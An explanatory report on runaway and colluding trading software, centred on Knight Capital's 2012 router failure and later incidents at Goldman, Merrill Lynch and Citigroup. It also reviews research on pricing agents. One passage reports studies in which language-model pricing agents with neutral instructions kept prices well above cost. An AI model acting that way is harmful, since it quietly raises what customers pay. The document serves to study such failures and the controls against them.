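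A spending limit on each bot would have protected its owner from the worst outcomes, but bots with low limits would have lost to bots with higher ones, and the contests would have continued. Flashbots, a research and development organisation, changed the auction instead. Bots send their bids privately to miners, so they can't see one another's bids and keep outbidding each other. They also pay nothing if they lose, which removes the reason to keep raising a losing bid.

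The first block built this way appeared on 11 February 2021. By May, miners with 97.6% of Ethereum's computing power were taking part, according to *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (Weintraub, Torres and colleagues, 2022). Gas prices fell steeply in early April, and no major change to Ethereum's software explains the timing. But the fall is only correlated with miners taking part, and people disagreed about its cause even then. Prices rose again from September.

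The bots' owners did not necessarily save money. Weintraub and colleagues found that powerful miners earned more than twice as much as before from this kind of trading, while everyone else's share shrank. A bot that can't see its rivals' bids has to guess how much will win, and the miner keeps the whole bid. The new design reduced the public contests and the failed transactions that came with them, but bots still competed for the prizes in private.

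Newer evidence comes from Base, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. In July 2025 Base replaced each two-second auction with ten 0.2-second auctions. In *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026) compared 3,032 trading bots with 8,053 equally busy accounts that did not compete for first place. Between June and August the bots' fees per unit of gas fell by 59% more than the comparison group's change predicted. Shorter auctions give rivals less time to arrive. They also give prices on different exchanges less time to drift apart, so each prize is smaller.

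One weakness of the comparison is that the other accounts paid almost nothing to begin with, so a general percentage fall in fees would barely show up in their payments. But the bots' fees dropped when the new auctions began rather than drifting down beforehand, and prices were about equally volatile in the two months. As with Amazon's redesign, the change applied to every bidder at once, so nobody had to put themselves at a disadvantage by holding back first.

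### High prices without a fault

Pricing programs can also keep prices high when they all work well. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn more over time. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to charge more than the competitive price, and earned roughly 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

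Critics replied that this took hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, far more than a real shop could run, and that a smarter competitor could exploit the programs while they learned. The result also depended on the settings and on both sellers using the same method. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven other learning programs in every possible pairing. Two sellers offered identical goods, and the cheaper one won all the customers. After ten million rounds, prices in 25 of the 28 pairings were close to cost, as economic theory predicts. The most striking exception was a program called UCB playing against a copy of itself, where prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

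*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that language models don't need the long practice and that a firm can instruct them in ordinary words. Bichler and colleagues tested different versions of these agents in the same market. In one version, the model read the full record of both sellers' recent prices and chose a new price every round, and two such agents kept prices well above cost. In another, the model saw only a summary of past results and updated its plan every 25 rounds, giving a range of prices with a probability for each. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards cost. Their instructions were neutral and did not ask for high prices.

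When Bichler and colleagues mixed two kinds of pricing agent, one sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly. This is similar to how profnath undercut bordeebook, except that the price stayed within a profitable range. Both sellers could end up charging more than cost.

The main criticism of this research is that its markets are too simple. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real firms use different models and instructions, change prices at different times and know different things. Experimenters have begun to use more varied agents. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a market of four firms, each run by a cheap model from a different company. The mixed pairs in Bichler's experiments suggest that variety among agents doesn't always lower prices. But simulated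 customers who always buy from the cheapest seller are a poor basis for estimating what real shoppers would pay.

A limit meant to catch absurd prices would not detect sellers who keep prices moderately high. A $500 ceiling would have stopped the fly book within six rounds, starting from $134.97, but it would not affect two sellers who both charge $60 for a book they would otherwise sell for $40. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, each unit cost 1.00 and the highest permitted price was 5.00, so a firm could charge double its cost and stay far below the ceiling. A much lower ceiling would also block sellers who had good reasons to charge more, such as scarce stock. Having a person approve every price would not help much either, because each one would look normal.

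Unlike the owner of a runaway system, the sellers also have little reason to look for the problem, because they earn more and their customers pay for it. That leaves competition authorities to look for it. Bichler and colleagues warn them that checking an agent's instructions and underlying model is not enough, because prices also depend on what the agent can see and how often it acts.

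## Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of one program with a broken counter, unlike the pricing loop of 2011, which needed two programs. Knight was a broker in Jersey City that traded for customers and for itself, and accounted for about 10% of all trading in American listed shares.

The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineer warns against treating the order as a post-mortem, the review in which engineers explain how a failure happened. The SEC had to show which rules Knight had broken, so its order lists missing controls at length but gives little idea of what the staff saw on their screens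 or why they took the steps they did.

### The missing count

The fault was in SMARS, a router, or program that takes in orders and sends them to exchanges. Knight called each incoming order a parent order. SMARS could split a parent into smaller child orders, since there may not be enough shares on offer in one place to fill it. For a customer who wants 1,000 shares, the router might send a child order for 100, add 100 to a running count when the trade goes through, and repeat, stopping only when the count reaches 1,000.

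An old function of SMARS called Power Peg had a count of this kind. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the software so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if activated, but nothing activated it for seven years.

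A routine change finally switched Power Peg on. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme offering better prices to small investors, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, so that "yes" would now activate the new function. This was safe only if Knight had removed Power Peg from every server that might receive a flagged order.

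SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required such a check.

In *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (jrvarma.in), a finance professor calls the failure to retest Power Peg in 2005 the biggest mistake and the missed server perhaps the least serious. That seems right, because technicians will sometimes miss a server, and if Power Peg had still been counting shares, the eighth server would probably have filled its customers' orders and stopped.

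### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and began rapidly sending child orders, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is an average of nearly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 100 shares per trade. Some accounts, including an SEC press release (2013), give 4 million as the number of orders. The settlement order is more precise. It gives 4 million as the number of executions, or completed trades, and puts the number of orders the router sent only in the "millions".

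By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks (a long position). In the other 74, it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back.

Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, report that officials at the exchange noticed the problem and contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell, and that some Knight employees also sent alarmed messages to managers. Trading in all stocks on the exchange was 12% above the previous week's average for that minute in the first minute, and 116% above by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual level, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15.

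Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They looked through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*.

One of their attempts, removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, made things worse. Going back to the previous version is a standard response when software fails on the day of an update, and the new code seemed the likely cause. But the previous version contained Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so they now activated Power Peg on those seven servers as well. The SEC doesn't say when the code was removed, so it is unclear how much this contributed to the rise in trading up to 9:58.

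*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists automated rollback, in which software returns to its previous version without human action, among the controls that Knight's failure shows are needed. At Knight, this would have spread the fault faster. Rollback helps only if the old version can safely handle the orders now coming in, and Knight's old version contained Power Peg, which nobody had tested since 2005. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders even if nobody knew the cause.

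It is unclear who ended the trading. The SEC refers to the time when "Knight stopped sending the orders". But Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that exchange officials first called Knight at about 9:35 and had to call several times before deciding to shut the firm off. If the report is correct, the control that finally worked was the exchange's rather than Knight's.

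### From positions to losses

Knight lost about 7% of the combined value of its positions, compared with Infinium's 0.3% on its oil in 2010. Much of the difference probably comes from Knight's effect on prices, because a firm that drives a price up as it buys is likely to get less when it sells. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, they made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

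Knight also had to get rid of the positions quickly, because they were too large for its capital. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount.

Knight had to keep nearly all of its mistaken trades. The exchange cancelled only those at least 30% away from the price at the start of trading, which affected six of the 140 stocks it reviewed, according to Bloomberg News. After the flash crash, regulators had written clearer rules about which trades an exchange could cancel, so that traders would know which ones would stand.

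The single-stock trading halts introduced after the flash crash took effect in some of the shares. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said they had helped limit the damage, in a statement quoted in *SEC* (2012), a note by the law firm CMS. But each halt covered only one stock whose price had moved sharply, and the router was trading 154 stocks.

Knight first put the loss at $440 million, or about $10 million a minute, as Popper (2012) calculated in the New York Times. In its third-quarter results, Knight reported a trading loss of $457.6 million. Related expenses brought the total to $461.1 million, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*.

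The firm survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million on 6 August, in return for preferred stock convertible into about 73% of its ordinary shares. In its quarterly filing, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight disclosed "substantial doubt" about whether it could have continued. Knight also said that its brokerage subsidiaries had met their minimum capital requirements at all times, although the SEC later listed "significant net capital problems" among the consequences of the incident. Within a year Knight had merged with Getco, a trading firm that had joined the rescue.

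### Why the controls failed

Knight's systems produced signs of the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Some customers had sent flagged orders for pre-market trading, and from about 8:01 a.m. until the open, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails about them. Each email referred to SMARS and identified an error as "Power Peg disabled".

Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally review them as they came in, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is a little unfair to the recipients when it describes the emails as alerts that went untreated. Anyone who opened one would also have needed to know what Power Peg was to understand it, and Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier. The emails might have been more useful after 9:30, when staff were searching for the cause, but nobody used them then either.

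Knight checked for mistaken orders at several points before they reached SMARS, its order router. The 212 orders passed because nothing was wrong with them. The mistake arose later, inside the router, and Knight did not compare the orders leaving it with those that had entered.

The router, SMARS, did have a price limit. It would not buy at more than 9.5% above the best offer, or sell at more than 9.5% below the best bid, at the time it received the parent order. But the limit did not cover orders that arrived before the open and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 parent orders were of this kind. Even if it had covered them, the router could still have made any number of trades within 9.5% of the starting price.

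The unwanted positions built up in what Knight called the 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which adds long and short positions together instead of letting them cancel out. If the whole $6.65 billion ended up there, the position was more than 3,000 times the limit. The limit did not stop the buildup because Knight had not linked it to anything that could block an order. Elsewhere at Knight, certain strategies in one trading group shut down automatically when they passed a preset limit on profit and loss.

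That left people to enforce the limit, using a monitoring program called PMON. PMON showed positions only after trades had gone through, and it did not alert anyone when an account exceeded its limit. It did not display the limits either, so anyone watching had to know them already. On busy days, including 1 August, its figures fell behind and became inaccurate.

Even so, senior staff saw on PMON that a large volume of positions was building up in the 33 Account at the open. They could not quickly tell where these came from, because the account held several kinds of positions. In the formula for overspending, the time to notice was short, and staff spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and stopping the router.

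Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious failure, and the SEC concluded that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that they were astonished, since trading firms normally have a kill switch. But somebody has to be willing to use it, and disconnecting SMARS, which carried at least 1% of all trading in American listed shares, would have stopped customers' genuine orders too. A technician without written authority could easily have spent a few more minutes looking for a smaller fix, at a cost of about $10 million a minute.

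### If the $2 million limit had worked

A rough calculation shows how much a linked limit could have saved. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

At that rate, the 33 Account would have reached its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. A 7% loss on $2 million, the same percentage Knight lost on its full position, would have been about $140,000.

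The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is certainly wrong. Trading figures from the exchange suggest that the router started slowly and sped up over the first half hour. But a slower start hardly changes the result. If the router began at a fiftieth of its average rate, it would have reached the limit in about 41 seconds, still with a position of only $2 million.

Delay in the control itself matters more. A limit that relied on PMON's figures would have used old information. If those figures were a minute behind and the router ran at its average speed, Knight would have built up another $150 million or so in positions before the limit took effect, and might have lost about $10 million. To avoid this, the control would have to count orders as they left for the market, as the SEC's market access rule calls for. Knight's position limits did not count open orders.

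An automatic limit on the 33 Account would also have been awkward. The account held positions from several sources, so ordinary business would have used up part of the $2 million, and the limit might have stopped trading on days when nothing was wrong. A firm that keeps losing business to false alarms is likely to raise its limit, but Knight could have raised its limit a long way and still reduced the loss. A limit of $200 million, a hundred times higher, would have taken effect in about 80 seconds at the average rate and kept the loss to around $14 million.

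An automatic limit also needs to stop the right system. Staff could not tell which system was filling the account, and a simple limit that stopped market orders based on the account's contents might not have identified it either. The limit would probably have had to block orders from every system that used the account.

Knight could have avoided both problems by comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next child order is wrong, whatever the account holds. This check does not require choosing a sensible dollar figure, and it identifies the router as the source. It would have given Knight a second stop rule, outside Power Peg, using information already available in another part of its system.

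The finance professor at jrvarma.in objects to the SEC's demand for such controls. He argues that software that receives orders only from other software would not normally repeat their checks, just as a bank's program doesn't ask for the customer's password again at every step. This is a fair reason not to check incoming orders twice. But SMARS turned one order into many, while a password stays the same as it passes through a system. SMARS did this at the last point before the market, so no earlier check could have detected what it was about to send.

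He also suspects that the SEC drew up a long list of failings because it was awkward to fine a firm $12 million over one uncopied file. The two mistakes he considers most serious, leaving Power Peg on the servers and failing to retest it, came years before the rule that Knight broke. He may be right about some of the list. But the missing link between the limit and the router mattered, because a working link would have contained this fault and many others that nobody had thought of.

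*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviews published designs for trading systems built on language models and finds that none describes a kill switch, or a limit on orders before they reach the market, outside the model. A firm that used one of these research designs might well add its own limits. But Knight had limits too, and they were not connected to the program that sent the orders.

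### Reviews that listed controls

Knight had reviewed its controls several times in the year before the failure. Its compliance department began the first review before the market access rule took effect in July 2011. Staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, and they concluded that Knight complied with the rule. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or consider that PMON could not block an order. PMON could pass such a review because it showed positions after trades, as intended.

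The department also had to write a description of Knight's controls for later reviewers. The description left out whole parts of the business. It did not cover the firm's lead market-making desk until July 2012, nearly a year late, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. Reviewers spent much of their time correcting the document before they could evaluate anything. They also disagreed about whether certain procedures required them to judge the controls or only to confirm that the controls existed.

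The procedure meant to test whether the controls were reasonable did not cover two kinds of control, either of which might have stopped SMARS: one to reject orders that would take the whole firm past its capital limit, and one to reject duplicate orders.

Knight had also had a recent warning. In October 2011, it used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. On Monday morning, the lead market-making desk was still using that data to generate price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. In response, it restricted the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a list. These repairs were sensible, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders without anything to stop them.

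WatersTechnology's *Knight Rises—and Falls* recounts an earlier incident of this kind. In June 2002, before the market opened, a Knight system sent out large orders to sell one company's shares at less than a sixth of their price. The share price fell by almost half before it recovered.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate that the market access rule requires. He should have certified that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but the document stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error, and they too believed that Knight complied.

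The certificate's wording probably made no difference to what happened in August. A correctly worded certificate would have been false, and the chief executive would most likely have signed it anyway, because every review that reached him had come to the same conclusion. The certificate made him responsible for the controls but gave him no new information about them. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC unit that investigated the case, said that brokers must ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". A reviewer at Knight who didn't know Power Peg existed could still have asked the router's engineers that question, and might have learned that nothing would stop the router automatically.

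The SEC announced the settlement on 16 October 2013, in its first case under the market access rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about as much as it lost every 70 seconds during the failure. The SEC also found that Knight had broken the rules on short selling, because the router marked short sales as ordinary ones and sold shares without first arranging to borrow them.

Knight had already brought in IBM to review its systems in 2012. The settlement required a further review by an independent consultant, covering Knight's order routers, its response to incidents, how it developed and installed software, and whether its capital limits were linked automatically to the entry of orders. Knight could propose alternatives to the consultant's recommendations, but if the two could not agree, Knight had to accept the original recommendations. It could not dismiss the consultant without the approval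 of SEC staff, or give the consultant other work for two years afterwards. Once the changes were in place, the consultant had to return within 180 days and report on whether Knight was using them.

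## Limits, kill switches and audits at trading firms since 2013

Knight's position limit failed because it wasn't connected to the router. Over the following decade, several large firms still sent huge orders by mistake, even though they had working blocks between their traders and the market. Staff lifted some of the blocks, managers had set others far too high, and at Citigroup in 2022 the blocks stopped more than half of a $444 billion order but let the rest through.

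The first big failure of this period resembled Knight's. On 16 August 2013, Everbright Securities, a Chinese broker, was trading a fund against the shares in it. A faulty function for resending unfilled orders produced about 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion) of buy orders in roughly two seconds. About 7.27 billion yuan of the orders went through, and the main Shanghai share index jumped by more than 5%. China's securities regulator found that the program did not effectively check these orders against the money available.

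### Goldman Sachs, August 2013

Four days later, Goldman Sachs also had a fault, and a block took effect. The bank had just installed new software for trading options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. Goldman stored conditional offers that were supposed to stay inside the bank until a customer's order matched one. According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error turned these offers into live orders, all priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

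Goldman's systems automatically blocked outgoing options messages when they exceeded a certain rate. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a lawyer's summary of the case, an employee repeatedly lifted these blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. He worked in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the options trading systems. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that nobody had told the unit about the new software and that the options traders had not authorised him to lift the blocks. He believed he had the authority, and no one objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

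The Goldman employee's decision to lift the block is easier to understand given what he knew. A block triggered by the message rate shows only that the system is sending many messages, which can also happen on a busy day. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on these blocks and that the staff responsible did not fully understand it. The later European rule on repeated executions also lets a designated person turn a system back on. Such a rule would have helped at Goldman only if it required that person to find out from the traders why the system had stopped before restarting it.

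Goldman compared the prices of its options orders with a range of acceptable prices, but the range was much wider before the market opened than during the day. A range close to the daytime one would have caught thousands of the $1 orders without depending on anyone's judgement.

Goldman noticed the problem before the opening and began cancelling orders, but could not cancel them all in time. About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes. The bank could have lost $500 million but lost about $38 million, because the exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. The exchanges' rules on mistaken trades therefore limited the loss far more than Goldman's own controls did. Knight had to keep nearly all its trades, so a firm can't count on exchanges to cancel or reprice its mistaken trades.

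The SEC also found a weakness that played no part in the incident. Goldman calculated its capital usage only once every 30 minutes, left several business units out of the calculation for months, and had no automatic way to stop orders if usage went over the limit. A firm building up positions at Knight's average rate would accumulate about $4.4 billion in 30 minutes. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

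### Merrill Lynch's very high limits

Merrill Lynch had limits that automatically blocked large orders, but they were set so high that mistakes could get through without staff lifting them. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) gives the example of a stock that normally traded about 79,000 shares a day. Merrill's limit for a single order was 5 million shares, or about 63 days' normal trading. Some other trading strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the investigation began.

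The SEC linked Merrill's orders to at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. In one, Merrill used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares in Qualys, a software company, and the price fell more than 99% in under two seconds, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. In another, a trader sent an order for 200,000 shares in Tyco to the market all at once, although the customer had asked to have it spread over the day. The price rose 4% in less than two seconds.

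Both orders were well under 5 million shares. A much lower limit would have blocked them, but it could also have blocked the Tyco customer's order even if it had been handled correctly, since the mistake was in the speed, not the size. A fixed limit also doesn't suit every stock. Five million shares may be an ordinary amount for a stock that trades 100 million a day but far too many for one that trades 79,000. A limit set as a percentage of normal daily volume adjusts for this, though it still needs a separate limit on speed.

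In the worst case, on 17 May 2013, a trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares in Anadarko Petroleum, about 12% of a normal day's volume, with less than a minute of trading left. Part of the order seemed to be stuck, so the trader entered another for 150,000 shares and told the algorithm to sell aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent in the last second of the day, according to ICE's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016). The exchanges cancelled every trade at or below $87.56.

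These were mostly people's mistakes, carried out by software, so they are little help in understanding faulty loops. They are still good evidence about limits, because a limit on orders works the same way whether a person or a program made the mistake. Merrill also had plenty of warning that its controls were letting bad orders through. Between July 2011 and October 2014, it asked the exchanges more than 200 times, or about five times a month, to undo trades as clearly erroneous, and each request was a sign that an order had passed a control meant to stop it.

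### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The best-documented failure since Knight's began when a trader at Citigroup's London trading company typed a number into the wrong box. The company's "Delta One" desk sold clients products that rise and fall in step with shares. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked to sell futures on an index of shares from around the world. The bank would take on the client's exposure, so the trader set out to offset part of it by selling shares, starting with $58 million of European ones.

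A spreadsheet tool that the trader could have used to work out the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system, PTE. PTE had one box for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

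The trader checked the size before going on, but the field they looked at relied on a price feed that was not working. Without a price, the system used −1, so it multiplied 58 million units by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct value.

PTE then opened a window with 711 warnings. Some were for hard blocks, which a trader could not override and which applied to any order in a single company's shares above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion, out of 349 in the basket. Most of the warnings were for soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss. The window showed only 18 lines at a time, so reading every warning would have meant scrolling through about 40 screens. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks with one click, and overrode them without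 scrolling down.

One soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, which was the warning that mattered most. It was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing price feed it did not give the basket's value. It read: "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." ("Wave notional" was the system's term for the value of the whole basket.)

A final confirmation window correctly showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". The trader may have seen this as another routine step after just dismissing hundreds of warnings at once.

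The orders went to CitiSmart, the bank's system for carrying out trades. It rejected seven of them because of missing data or closed markets, and started selling the rest in small pieces over the day, following each share's usual trading pattern. Meanwhile, automatic controls suspended 242 more orders.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
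| Rejected by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Started selling | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended while selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to sell when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares but sold $1.4 billion on exchanges in 13 countries in just under 14 minutes. At that average pace, the intended sale would have taken about 35 seconds. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, then recovered. The bank lost $48 million.

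The slow pace of selling was meant to get a good price, but it also did a lot to contain the loss, because most of the $189 billion was still inside Citigroup when the trader found the mistake. If the trader had chosen an algorithm that sold immediately, the bank would have had much less time to cancel.

Most of the suspensions seem to have come from a limit on the rate of messages, since CitiSmart generated 234 alerts of that kind. Another limit suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 15% from where it was when the order arrived, but it stopped only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic was causing unusually large price swings, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. The FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

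### People watching the screens

Citigroup also had two teams meant to catch mistakes like this. One monitored orders sent through CitiSmart by the bank's own desks, but its staff were on leave that day. At 8:48, six minutes before the trader began entering the basket, the team handed its work to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders. Within seconds of the basket reaching CitiSmart, the covering desk's screen had 284 alerts about orders worth more than $25 million each. It was possible to tell from the alerts that all these orders came from one trader.

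The covering desk did not pass them on. Clients were asking why the market had fallen, so its staff phoned other desks and searched the news for an explanation. They did not learn that Citigroup was involved until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the orders.

The other team monitored trading for signs of a disorderly market. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about message rates, so the team saw only eight. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

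The trader found the mistake almost by chance at 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly. The bank's risk system should have shown the desk with a bet of about $1.075 billion on a rise in share prices. Instead it showed an $800 million bet on a fall, and the figure was growing. The trader went back to PTE, found the basket and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30.

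It therefore took ten of the 14 minutes for anyone to notice the problem, and the person who did was not looking for it. At the average rate, the bank sold another $350 million of shares in the last three and a half minutes.

Citigroup's London desk lacked two hard blocks, and the FCA found that either would have stopped every order in the basket. The first was a block on the value of whole baskets. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had had one since May 2013, and in 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The second was a block on orders for more than 95% of a share's average daily volume. The same system applied such a block only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms.

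The New York limit was loose, at almost 70 times the size of the intended trade. It would have stopped a $444 billion basket, but a basket 60 times too large would have come to less than $3.5 billion and passed. Even a very loose limit can stop the largest mistakes. Merrill's limits did not do even this, because its orders were disruptive at a fraction of the permitted size.

### Who can pull the plug

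A trading firm, its broker and the exchange may each have a kill switch, but each switch stops different orders. The firm can cancel the orders of a single algorithm, trader or desk, and it knows what the orders were for. A broker can stop only the orders that pass through it, so a customer with several brokers may keep trading through the others. An exchange can cut a firm off even if the firm's staff don't answer the phone, as officials reportedly decided to do with Knight. But it can do so only in its own market, whereas Citigroup's basket was selling in 13 countries.

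A kill switch works only if it cancels orders waiting at the exchange and stops the program from sending new ones. Otherwise the program may replace the cancelled orders. In a system like CitiSmart, the most useful order to cancel is the original large one, because that prevents all the small ones that would follow.

A year before the big basket, Citigroup's order router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one company's shares. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m. The bank's technicians sought approval from a trading desk, then cancelled the original order by 2:45, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks. By then the router had produced 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second, about 650,000 of them would have come in the 18 minutes after the exchange noticed.

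The cause is relevant to a dispute about Knight, in which a finance professor argued that software should not have to repeat checks that other software has already made. Citigroup had asked its technicians to remove some checks from the router because CitiSmart already made them. Because of a bug, this also switched off the router's test for duplicate small orders, along with checks on volume and price, for four months. The risk staff noticed nothing, because a control that is switched off sends no alerts. The case suggests that a firm should test the remaining checks after removing one. It doesn't prove that every repeated check is worthwhile, since the bank never meant to remove the test for duplicates.

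The European requirement for a kill function has applied since 2018. According to the annex to the FCA notice, a firm's compliance staff must be in contact with the people who can use the kill function. The firm must also test its systems before using them and set limits in advance. Citigroup was subject to these rules in 2021 and 2022.

The main argument against a switch that cuts off a whole firm is that it can leave the firm unable to adjust its hedges, the positions it holds to offset other risks. For example, a firm that has sold options to its customers may need to keep buying or selling shares as prices change. If it loses access to the market, it may be left with a large risk it never intended to take.

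Citigroup's desk faced this problem on a small scale. Cutting the desk off as soon as the mistake began would have left the bank with much of the client's $1.075 billion exposure. The full exposure would have lost the bank $10.75 million for every 1% fall in share prices, so prices would have had to fall about 4.5% before the desk was reconnected for the loss to match that from the mistake. A fall that large can happen on a very bad day, but it is unlikely in the 15 minutes it might take to find one mistyped order.

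Firms also have options short of halting all trading. They can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the others running, or keep a separate route to the market, such as a second broker, so that traders can hedge by hand. A switch could also allow only orders that reduce the firm's positions, but this requires an accurate count of those positions, and Knight's count was late and wrong on the day its trading system failed.

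On the afternoon of its mistake, Everbright sold index futures and funds to hedge the shares it had bought, before telling the public that the morning's jump in prices was an error. The regulator treated this as insider trading and imposed penalties of about 523 million yuan. A firm that keeps trading after a runaway knows something important that its counterparties do not.

### What the reviews found

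Firms covered by the European rules must also assess themselves every year and report on their algorithms and trading strategies, how they approve and control them, their plans for disruptions, the results of stress tests and whether they comply with the other rules. Risk staff write the report, and internal auditors check it. This goes further than the yearly certificate that Knight's chief executive signed, because someone has to examine the systems and record what they found.

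Merrill's reviews under American rules resembled Knight's. According to SEC Actions, the firm checked that its controls existed and worked as expected, but not that the limits were low enough to be effective. A limit of 5 million shares would pass such a test because it would block an order for 6 million. The exchanges found that some of Merrill's written descriptions of its controls were incomplete or wrong, as Knight's had been. The SEC also found fault with the certificates that Merrill's chief executive provided for 2013 and 2014. Merrill paid $12.5 million to settle the SEC's case, then the largest penalty under the market access rule, and $3 million to the exchanges. It did not admit or deny the findings in either case.

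Citigroup's internal auditors were more critical. In June 2018 they tested 19 controls on the Delta One business and rated 79% effective. In November 2020 they tested 31 and rated only 61% effective. In both years, just three of the controls they tested were automatic. The 2020 audit also found that the business relied heavily on manual work, with 87 spreadsheets and similar tools in use worldwide for tasks such as pricing and recording trades.

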